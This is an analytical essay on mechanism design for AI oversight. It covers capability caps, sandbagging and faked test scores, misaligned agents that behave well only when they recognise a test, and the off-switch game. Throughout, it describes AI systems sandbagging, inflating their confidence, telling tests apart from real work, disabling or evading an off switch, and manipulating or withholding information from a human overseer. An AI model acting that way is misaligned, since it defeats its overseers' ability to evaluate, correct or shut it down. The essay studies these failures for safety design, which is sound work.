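|---|---|---|
| No cap | 39.6 | 0% |
| Ideal caps, and agents sandbag | 37.2 | 90% |
| One cap of 0.749 for everyone | 37.1 | 97% |
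| Ideal caps, and the designer knows every agent's ability | 37.0 | 100% |

Sandbagging does little damage here because the ideal caps for the most capable types differ by less than 0.09. It could do much more damage if bias rose more steeply.

Bergemann and colleagues also consider a bias that is 0.08 for the weakest and strongest agents and reaches 0.48 in between. If abilities are spread evenly, the best cap stays at about 0.57 for abilities between 0.57 and 0.84, then rises to 0.92. Agents in the middle range get the same cap whether or not they sandbag, while the strongest can earn a higher one by showing what they can do.

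The companies' policies generally require more precautions for more capable models. If a model prefers to avoid those precautions because they restrict what it can do, the policies reward sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming on tests. Some precautions, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, may not restrict the model at all, in which case they give it no reason to sandbag.

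### Scores that an agent has not earned

The good result for bias that falls as ability rises depends on agents being unable to fake ability, but models cheat on tests, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent with an ability of 0.9 cheats to score 1, it gets a cap that the designer meant for a less biased agent. The designer therefore has to secure the test against scores that are too high as well as too low.

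Faking is easier still when the agent reports on itself. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that states how confident it is of success and may act without approval only if that stated confidence is high enough. Its reward includes a penalty for inaccurate confidence, equal to the squared error in the simplest case. Suppose its true chance of success is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.8. Claiming 0.8 instead of 0.6 adds $0.2^2=0.04$ to its expected penalty, so it will exaggerate whenever acting without approval is worth more than 0.04.

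Lovén and colleagues prove that when some tasks exceed an agent's reliable competence, it can't be maximally helpful, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous all at once. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the reward favoured inflated confidence in three families of open models. This doesn't show that a model exaggerates on purpose.

### What the designer has to know

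The designer also has to know in advance how bias varies with ability, because the test measures only ability. Suppose she believes that bias falls with ability, as in the first example, when it actually rises, as in the second. She announces caps that rise with the score, so every agent scores honestly and the results look exactly as she expected. But the strongest agent gets a cap of 0.9 when its ideal cap is 0.70. Her average loss is 38.4 thousandths, so she achieves only 44% of the possible improvement. In this example, a mistaken belief about bias increases her loss more than sandbagging does.

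She can allow for her uncertainty if she is aware of it. In a second application, Bergemann and colleagues suppose that the agent can take any action and that only its bias is uncertain. If the resulting cap is above every possible bias, the best single cap is

$$1-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]},$$

so both a larger average bias and a wider spread of possible biases call for a tighter cap. If the designer is sure that the bias is 0.3, she sets the cap at 0.70. If she thinks that it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, she sets it at 0.64 and loses 0.057 on average. If she could find out which it was before setting the cap, she would lose 0.046. The difference is what research into the agent's bias would be worth to her.

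No developer has measured $b(c)$. A model's preferences can also change with its prompt, so a single ability level may not correspond to a single bias.

### Keeping to the announced rule

The designer may be tempted to change the rule after seeing a score. Suppose she announces a cap of 0.749 for everyone, and an agent honestly scores 1. She now knows its bias is 0.3 and would like to lower its cap to 0.70. If agents expect this, those with abilities above 0.749 can all score exactly 0.749. She then learns only that each is at least that capable, and her best cap for the group is again 0.749. In this example, if she can't commit to the rule, she no longer learns exactly how capable her strongest agents are, but their work doesn't get worse.

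A designer may also want to loosen a rule when circumstances change. Bergemann and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment that links deployment to measured ability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

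When a rival catches up, a company's payoff changes, which can give it a reason to change a rule it has committed to. The designer in the model never has this reason because her payoff is fixed. A guarantee proved for the old rule may not hold for the new one, and an agent that expects competition to change the rules has less reason to respond to them as written.

Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and that a designer might revise the mechanism after seeing what agents do. Lynne Kiesling, an economist who works on electricity markets, develops this into an objection on her blog, Knowledge Problem. She describes evaluation followed by deployment as a slow loop that runs once, and argues that a sound system keeps comparing its state with a target and correcting the difference.

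Her example is a market in which devices such as water heaters and car chargers bid for electricity every few minutes. If they demand too much, the price rises and some of them cut back. In a year-long trial with over a hundred households, those on real-time prices cut their peak demand by 15 to 17 percent, while the local power line stayed within a limit that changed over time. She also argues that someone must have the authority to revise the rules when conditions change. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the designer's beliefs about agents are fixed, and nobody has that role.

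Continuous correction works well for electricity because the operator can measure demand and reduce it by raising the price before the line fails. An AI agent might conceal its actions or do permanent damage between corrections. Revising the limits also weakens the agent's incentive to be honest. If it expects the designer to tighten its limits later because of what it shows her now, it may sandbag even when a higher score would currently raise its cap.

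Kiesling's point about who may revise the rules is harder to answer. Anthropic was entitled to drop the pledge that restrained it. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would let the rules adapt without leaving that decision to the company. The revision procedure would then be part of the mechanism, and the designer would need to commit to it.

### Tests that an agent can't recognise

Developers test an AI agent's conduct as well as its ability, but a misaligned agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines what happens when the agent can't tell a test from real work. In the paper's model, the designer can only test the agent and then decide whether to deploy it. She can't restrict or punish it.

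An aligned agent always prefers the good action. In deployment, a good action gives the designer $G$ and a bad one gives her $-1$, while a misaligned agent gets $R$ from a bad action and $-1$ from a good one. If the designer doesn't deploy the agent, both get 0. Actions in a test have no direct payoff.

The designer runs $N$ tests, clearing the agent's memory each time, and makes the tests look the same as the real task. Since the agent can't tell these occasions apart, it has to take the good action with the same probability $p$ on each of them. If she deploys it only after $N$ good results, a misaligned agent expects to gain

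$$p^N\bigl[(1-p)R-p\bigr].$$

This is largest at $p=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}$. The system doesn't always behave well, because it would then also behave well in deployment, and it would rather not be deployed than do that.

| Tests, with $R=1$ | Chance of a good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

More tests make the misaligned agent behave better on each occasion, but they also make it much less likely to pass them all.

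The designer doesn't have to commit to this scheme in advance. Suppose $G$ is 0.5 and she thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent is misaligned. Without tests she wouldn't deploy it, because she would expect to lose 0.1. After three good results, that chance falls to about 3%, and deploying the agent is in her interest. After a bad result, she knows that it is misaligned and doesn't want to deploy it.

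Commitment becomes essential if the agent remembers earlier tests. A misaligned agent can then behave well until the last point at which the designer might deploy it, when it knows that the task is real, so the designer learns nothing from good test results. She could try to restore the uncertainty by picking the number of tests at random, from 0 to 99. The misaligned agent's best choice is then to take the bad action immediately, and she would catch it 99% of the time, because the first task is real only one time in a hundred.

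But in one draw out of a hundred, the rule requires her to deploy an agent she hasn't tested. If she thinks that 40% of agents are misaligned, she will want to break the rule and test it first. An agent that expects this will behave well on the first task, and the scheme fails. Chen and colleagues prove that if she can't commit and the agent remembers the tests, no arrangement of tests improves on her initial beliefs.

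Developers can clear a model's memory by starting a fresh copy, but making a test look like real work is harder. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that leading models distinguish tests from deployment with accuracy well above chance. Chen and colleagues show that a committed designer can still screen out misaligned agents when the clues are imperfect, given enough tests and provided that every clue has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. If a clue occurs only in real work, the agent can take the bad action when it sees that clue and behave well the rest of the time.

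The designer also has to judge correctly whether each tested action was good. This is easier for a mathematical proof than for a project that takes months, which is also harder to simulate. A misaligned agent may also have less reason to behave well if it expects a similar agent to replace it when it fails, a problem Chen and colleagues leave to later work.

### Limiting what a hostile AI can affect

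A designer who can't find out whether an AI is aligned can still limit the damage if it isn't. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) suppose that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. The designer gains 1 from treating a patient who benefits and loses 1 from treating one who doesn't, so without further information she would treat nobody. She gives an AI a new fact about the patients that splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how that fact relates to their need for treatment.

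At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this truthfully. The designer treats them and gains 0.4 per patient in the population. At worst, the AI falsely reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Checking this report against her records doesn't reveal that it is false, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches them. She treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 per patient in the population.

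She can protect herself by limiting what the AI knows. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the AI's information separates only 1% of all patients from the rest. The AI can then cause wrong decisions about at most that 1%. It can't plausibly recommend treating the other 99%, because only about a quarter of them need treatment and she would treat them only if at least half did. This protection fails if half of all patients need treatment. Just over half of the 99% group would then need it, so the AI could get her to treat everyone by claiming that every patient belongs to that group.

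In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) also let the designer fix how many patients the AI treats in each group. She should first rely on the AI in groups where treatment is about equally likely to help or harm. In groups where treatment usually harms, she should allow information that could prove a patient will benefit, but limit information that could prove a patient won't.

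Suppose 25% of a group need treatment and the AI must treat 6.25% of the group. With unrestricted information, an aligned AI can choose only patients who benefit, for a gain of 0.0625, and a hostile one can choose only patients who don't, for an equal loss. If the designer limits the information so that no patient's chance of benefiting looks lower than 20%, the aligned AI may still be able to find enough patients who are certain to benefit. At worst, the hostile one can choose patients with a 20% chance, so the largest loss falls to 0.0375.

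This bound requires no theory of the AI's preferences, and it holds whether or not the AI finds an equilibrium. But the designer must know how informative the AI's inputs could be, even though she doesn't know what they predict. She must also know that the AI can affect patients only by choosing whom to treat. A hospital can enforce that with a program that returns a list of names, but an agent that can also edit the medical records could change the data she uses to set the limits.

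## The off-switch game

In the mechanisms described so far, the AI has goals of its own, and the designer tries to steer or contain it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, instead consider a robot whose only aim is to get a human what she wants, although it isn't sure what that is. They were trying to address the old worry that an agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve that goal once it is switched off.

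The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or *defer*, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch. In mechanism-design terms, $U$ is the human's type, and her decision is a report of whether $U$ is positive. Both players receive the same payoff, so she has no reason to misreport.

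A human who judges perfectly lets the robot act when $U$ is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Deferring therefore yields $\max(U,0)$, which is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. Averaging over everything the robot considers possible gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

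Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting yields 7 on average and deferring yields 9, because the human prevents an expected loss of 2. Deferring is still better if the robot is more confident. If the probability of +10 is 0.99, acting yields 9.7 on average and deferring yields 9.9.

The robot defers because the human's decision depends on $U$. If lightning hit the switch 10% of the time regardless of $U$, waiting would yield only 6.3, and the robot would do better to act. A robot that already knew $U$ would gain nothing by deferring, and any doubt about the human's judgement would give it a reason not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build systems that are uncertain about their objectives.

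### Human error and the cost of asking

People make mistakes, and it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer a toddler an off switch. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, deferring in the first example yields

$$0.9\times10\,(1-e)\;-\;0.1\times20\,e\;=\;9-11e.$$

This falls below 7 when $e$ exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. More generally, write $G$ for the expected gain from the good cases (9 here) and $L$ for the expected loss from the bad ones (2 here). The robot prefers deferring to acting when

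$$e<\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Both sides of this inequality describe what the robot believes, so a robot that underestimates her judgement may override her when it shouldn't.

The limit can be very low. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that might book a hotel for its user. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Here $G$ is 40.5 and $L$ is 0.5, so it will book without asking if it thinks she gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2% of the time. A sufficiently confident robot won't defer, however rare misleading answers are.

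A constant error rate is unrealistic, because people tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that the human approves the action with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means worse judgement. In the first example, with a $\beta$ of 5, she blocks the good action 12% of the time and allows the bad one 2% of the time, so deferring yields 7.9. With a $\beta$ of 10, deferring yields only 6.3, so the robot acts without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

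Asking may also carry a penalty. Perfect advice is worth 2 in the example, so the robot won't ask if the penalty is higher than that. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes one penalty for the AI to ask and another for the human to check. When she steps in, the benefit of her correction has to make up for both penalties. When she would have trusted the AI anyway, asking is a pure loss. *The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves out uncertainty about preferences and studies when an AI and a human should use a limited supply of oversight.

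If the robot's beliefs are right, the human does better on average when the robot overrides her for these reasons. Neth replies that once humans can err, the designer has to give the robot the right prior (its initial beliefs about $U$). This is presumably just as hard as writing down the right reward, and the game was attractive because the designer didn't have to do that.

The designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

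A robot can also want the human's answer without being willing to obey it. Suppose that in the first example she errs 25% of the time, and she says no. The chance that the action is bad rises from 10% to 25%, but its expected value is still positive, at 2.5, so a robot free to choose after hearing her would act anyway. Neth therefore distinguishes learning her answer from deferring to her, which also commits the robot to doing what she says.

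### When each side knows something different

Even two players who never make mistakes may do better if the robot sometimes doesn't ask. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI assistant that has to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for one of these versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the payoff to both players if the code runs.

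| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The best joint strategy is for the assistant to run the older code without asking and to ask only about the newer code. The user then knows from the question that the assistant has the newer code, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

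The robot can always defer to the human at no loss if she knows everything it knows, as in the original game, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks before running code if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

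Letting the robot send more messages can also make it defer less, unless it can tell the human everything it knows. In the file example, it only has to name the code. She can then approve whichever code matches her computer, for an average payoff of 2, and the robot can always ask. Telling her everything becomes much harder when the robot knows far more than a person could read or understand.

In these games, the robot decides without asking only when that helps the human. But a user who discovers that her assistant ran code without permission can't easily tell whether it was following the best joint strategy or had misjudged what she wanted.

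### Robots that follow another decision theory

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem. The theorem shows that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses, provided that it maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that AI agents will meet these conditions. Designers may want agents that are especially sensitive to risk, as many people are, and such agents sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that knows its updating might go wrong can have good reason to refuse free information.

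These doubts matter less if the human is a perfect judge and the switch works automatically. Deferring to the human then yields $\max(U,0)$, which is at least as large as $U in every case, not just on average, so a robot will defer if it simply prefers options that are never worse.

When the human can make mistakes, the robot's attitude to risk can change its choice. Suppose $U$ is equally likely to be +10 or −20 and the human errs 15% of the time. Deferring yields 2.75 on average, so a robot that maximises expected utility defers. A risk-averse robot might instead start from the worst possible result and add each step up to a better result, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. It values deferring at about −1.1 and switching off at 0, so it switches itself off.

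That failure is at least a cautious one. But the same attitude could lead the robot to act without asking if acting had a known result and switching off had an uncertain one, as might be the case for a robot that runs a ventilator.

Neth concludes that strong assumptions about the agent allow interesting theorems but may not describe the systems people build. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but allow much weaker theorems.

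### A wrong model of what the human wants

The objections so far only weaken the guarantee. If the human rarely errs, asking her takes little effort and the robot has a reasonable prior, the robot will usually defer, and when it doesn't, she loses little or even gains. But a mistake in the robot's model of her preferences can remove the guarantee entirely.

Suppose a programming error reverses a sign in the first example, so the robot believes the bad case is worth +20. It now thinks $U$ is always positive, which makes $L$ zero, so it won't defer if the human's error rate is above zero. It expects 11 from acting and $11(1-e)$ from deferring. The theorem still holds for the robot's beliefs, but the human gets 7 on average instead of the 9 that a perfect judge with a working switch would have got her.

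Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an error in how the AI values outcomes can make the system worse than useless. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns a human's reward function while trying to maximise it.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI value the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever she says and ignores an order to shut down. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average. The other cases can't make up for this loss, because nothing in the game is worth more than 2.

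Her order gives the faulty AI information about which outcome to expect, but under its reward function, no outcome makes shutting down worthwhile. An off switch is most useful when something in the system has gone wrong, but the theorem's guarantee applies only if the robot's model is sound.

One reply is to give the robot a prior broad enough to include every preference the human might have. Carey answers that reasoning over all possible worlds and reward functions is intractable, so designers will use approximations, which can also contain errors.

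Checking how well a robot predicts a human's orders doesn't catch every mistake. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a trial period, then keep obeying unless it has predicted the human's orders accurately. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish between two actions, one of which is shutting down. It would predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test and then choose the wrong action every time.

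Even if the prior includes the right goal, the human's behaviour may not reveal it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses actions that are best under more than one goal. Suppose a robot considers two goals equally likely. One action is the single best choice under the first goal but ties with another for best under the second. If the robot sees the human take the action that is best under both goals, its confidence in the first goal rises only to two-thirds, however rational she is. In the paper's proposed solution, the human acts partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets her actions accordingly.

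### A robot that can learn for itself

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the first example, a robot that could judge $U$ with an error rate of $d$ would get $9-11d$ this way, compared with $9-11e$ from deferring. It would stop deferring once it expected to become a better judge of the human's preferences than she is.

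*Problem of fully updated deference*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into an objection to using uncertainty to secure the off switch. If the robot expects to be able to learn and then act, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even before it has learned anything. Making it believe that it can't learn any more doesn't help, because it would then treat its average estimate as a fixed goal.

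If the robot learns what the human wants, she may not need the switch. The danger is that it learns something else. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI with only two remaining theories of what people want, red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose it considers these equally likely and assigns 1 to guessing right and 0 to guessing wrong, so that a guess is worth 0.5 on average. If it expects people to produce something worth 0.6 by its own standards after switching it off, it will prefer shutdown to guessing. But it can get 1 by staying on, finding out which theory is right and then acting, so it will prefer that to shutdown.

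The same post reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell argued that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior had ruled out everything else, which should never happen. Until it was certain, he said, it would ask before doing anything that might be harmful. He added that if the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that differed from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit.

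Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops gathering evidence when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values. According to the post, the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

Whether Russell is right about 99.9% depends on how one measures the difference between the AI's utility function and people's. If 99.9% means that the AI's best outcome is nearly as good for people as their own best outcome, he is right by definition. But a utility function could agree with theirs on almost every ordinary decision and still omit something important, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how much harm such an omission can do under heavy optimisation. Russell's argument for deference is strongest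 while the human knows something that the robot can't learn in any other way, which becomes less likely as the robot becomes more capable.

### Making the switch independent of the robot's beliefs

Carey suggests a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system. If the AI in Carey's example must obey a shutdown order, the human can tell it to take the safe action and then shut it down if it takes the risky one. The human gets 0.9 on average, even though one system in ten has the wrong reward function.

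This protection fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which it would receive the order. Rewarding it heavily for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose makes it indifferent to shutdown, but then a trivial advantage, such as using the switch's parts for something else, is enough to make it avoid the switch.

Two recent proposals change what the AI values instead. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), where *corrigible* means accepting human correction, ranks the AI's safety aims strictly above its task, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the AI uncertain about human preferences but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend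 on the task. Both proposals still require the designer to get the AI to adopt these values.

Building an agent that meets the theorem's assumptions is difficult with current methods. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rule the theorem assumes, and training can instil the wrong goal, as it did in CoinRun. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a different route, proposed by Paul Christiano, in which developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown until deferring becomes a stable disposition. This route relies on the hope that training will select for that disposition, which the off-switch game doesn't guarantee.

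### Influencing the human's decision

A robot can leave the off switch alone but still persuade the human not to press it. Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition of corrigibility, quoted in *Human Control* (2023), therefore also requires that a system not manipulate or deceive its programmers.

The off-switch game gives the robot some reason not to manipulate the human. In the first example, if the robot persuades a perfect judge to approve everything, her answer no longer depends on $U$, and deferring yields 7 instead of 9. The robot shares her payoff, so it also loses 2 and would do better to help her judge correctly. But if it believes that she errs more than 18% of the time, the same threshold at which it would disable the switch, it gains by persuading her to approve everything. Persuasion is harder to detect than disabling the switch, because the switch still works and there is a record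 of the robot asking permission.

A robot with the sign error would also want her to approve everything. It might ask every time, and a designer who judged it by how often it asked would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) analyses a related setting from Elliott Thornley, in which an agent can change the chance that someone presses its shutdown button and cares only about the results. Suppose it values staying on at $A$ and shutting down at $B$, whatever the reason for the shutdown. If the chance of a press is $p$, its expected payoff is $(1-p)A+pB$, so it will minimise $p$ if $A>B$ and maximise it if $B>A$. An agent in the off-switch game has a reason to leave $p$ alone only because the human's decision contains information about $U$.

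The robot can also influence her by choosing what she sees. Garber and colleagues consider a human who infers nothing about the robot's information from its decision to ask her. They prove that giving her more information can make both players worse off. For example, a patient who reads about a drug's rare side effects might refuse it, although the robot recommends the drug only after ruling out those side effects for her. The robot then has a reason to withhold that information, even though it wants what is best for her and is right about the drug.

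A designer therefore has to protect the human's sources of information as well as the switch, for instance by giving her evidence from a source the robot can't filter or edit. This wouldn't protect her from a robot that changed what she wants, since she could then approve a harmful plan while fully understanding what it would do.

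## Feedback from people whose preferences can change

The off-switch game has a single human, and the robot shares her payoff. A developer who trains a model on human feedback hears from many people who disagree, and some of them may benefit from misreporting what they want.

Suppose three raters again set a model's level of caution, but their ideals are now 2, 4 and 9 and the developer puts no limits on their reports. The third rater can report 21, which raises the mean from 5 to 9, and the first can then report −19 to bring it down to 2. This contest has no equilibrium, because each rater can always move the mean to their own ideal. If the developer accepts only reports from 0 to 10, reports of 0, 2 and 10 are an equilibrium. The mean is then 4, a reasonable compromise, but all three reports are false.

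The median of the honest reports is also 4, and again no rater can gain by misreporting. Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The median works here because caution is a single number and each rater likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. A model's answers often have no such order. Suppose three raters rank four answers, and the developer uses the *Borda count*, which gives an answer one point each time a rater prefers it to another answer. Two raters rank the answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the third rater falsely ranks A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

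Developers already use something close to this rule. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) implicitly combines preferences by Borda count. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, draws a similar connection for a method that trains a model directly on people's comparisons, but notes that the connection can fail if developers show raters some kinds of answer more often than others.

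Replacing the Borda count with a cleverer voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a rule chooses one outcome from people's rankings without using chance, people may rank the outcomes in any order, and at least three outcomes can win. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person's favourite among the outcomes that can win is always chosen. Gibbard later showed that using chance helps little, because a strategyproof rule that uses it must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed outcomes.

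With two outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the outcome you like less can only help it win. With more than two outcomes, the designer has to restrict the preferences people may have, or charge them for their influence.

The usual restriction is to *single-peaked* preferences. Outcomes lie on a line, and each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they move from it in either direction. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is one of a family of strategyproof rules for such preferences. The designer can add fixed reports of her own before taking the median. If she adds two reports of 10 to the raters' 2, 4 and 9, the median becomes 9, so the most cautious rater decides, and still nobody gains by lying.

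The restriction can easily fail. Suppose a rater's favourite level of caution is 9, but they think a half-cautious model is the worst and prefer 2 to 6. If the other two raters report 2 and 6, an honest report of 9 gives a median of 6, but reporting 0 gives a median of 2, which this rater prefers.

### What one strategic rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this theory to RLHF. In their model, each rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and the rater's comparisons favour answers with higher rewards, with some random error. A strategic rater chooses false weights and makes all their comparisons as if those weights were true. The developer wants the highest average reward across the raters.

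Their simplest example has two raters and two features, such as humour and detail. The first rater cares only about humour and the second only about detail.

| | Humour | Detail | Total value, honest reports | Apparent value when the first rater lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Answer B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If the raters report honestly, the developer trains the model to give answer A, which is worth 1/2 to the first rater. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour, the developer chooses B. The first rater then gets 3/4 and the second gets nothing.

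A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten raters each care mildly about accuracy, and an eleventh cares only about a feature that one inaccurate answer has in a tiny amount. That answer also has a lot of a third feature, which nobody cares about. The eleventh rater claims to like the third feature as strongly as possible, which outweighs the ten mild preferences. The model then gives the inaccurate answer, and the group loses almost all the value it could have had so that one rater can gain a tiny amount. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would prevent this, but the lie about detail would still work.

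Full strategyproofness can also make the chosen answer worth much less to the raters as a group. If raters may rank answers in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to RLHF too. Suppose the method always follows the same one of ten raters, whose favourite answer is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others. A second answer is worth 0.99 to that rater and 1 to each of the other nine. The method chooses the first answer, for a total of 1, although the second would have given 9.99. Picking the rater at random does no better if each has a different favourite and they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total.

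These are worst cases, and the proofs don't measure how often real raters misreport. One rater among thousands usually has little influence on a mean or median, so strategic rating should matter most when a few specialists rate a sensitive topic or when a group coordinates its ratings.

### A median for reward functions

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what the model can do. Their method uses each rater's comparisons to estimate that rater's weights, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature separately and picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

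The method assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently. The best model then maximises every feature with a positive weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median weight matters, so the method is essentially a majority vote on whether to maximise or minimise each feature. A rater who likes detail can't get more of it by exaggerating, and has no reason to lie about humour.

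Answers A and B don't meet this condition, because the funnier answer has less detail. Many real answers involve similar trade-offs; for example, an answer can't be both as short and as thorough as possible. When more of one feature means less of another, a rater can again gain by pretending to dislike one to get more of the other.

The developer also has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, and an estimate with the wrong sign can create a small reason to lie. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain is proportional to

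$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out logarithmic terms. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons. The factor $\kappa$ is smaller when the comparisons are informative about every policy that a lie might produce. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF require this only for the best policy.

When everyone is honest, the paper limits the loss in average reward to an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n},$$

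again simplified. The second term grows with the number of raters, so doubling the group requires four times as many comparisons from each person to keep that term the same. The first term is supposed to shrink as the group grows, because the median then approaches the average. That happens if preferences are spread symmetrically, but it isn't true in general. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so the feature is good for the group overall, but the median is −0.1 and the method minimises it. Adding more raters from the same population doesn't help.

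### Paying for honesty and effort

Payments are another way around the theorem. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging each rater for the harm their report does to the others. In the humour example, the first rater's lie makes the second worse off by 1/2 and the liar better off by only 1/4, so a charge of 1/2 would leave the liar worse off overall. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) uses the same kind of payment when combining several groups' reward models.

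Most existing RLHF systems don't impose such a charge, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Developers normally pay raters, and few people would accept a job in which a strong opinion could cost them money. The charge also assumes that a rater's interest in the model can be valued in money, and that no outsider is paying them more to lie.

Many raters may just want to finish the job and have no wish to influence the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive raters beside strategic and ideologically motivated ones. If a developer pays a fixed amount per comparison, the quickest way to earn it is to click without reading. Taking the median limits the effect of exaggeration, but it can't recover the preferences of raters who never considered the question.

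*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) therefore includes both effort and truthfulness in a rater's strategy. The developer often can't check the raters' answers, because there is no independent record of which response is better. She could pay two raters when they agree. If careful raters each identify the better response 90% of the time, independently, they agree 82% of the time. But if both always click on the left-hand response, they agree and get paid every time, without reading either response.

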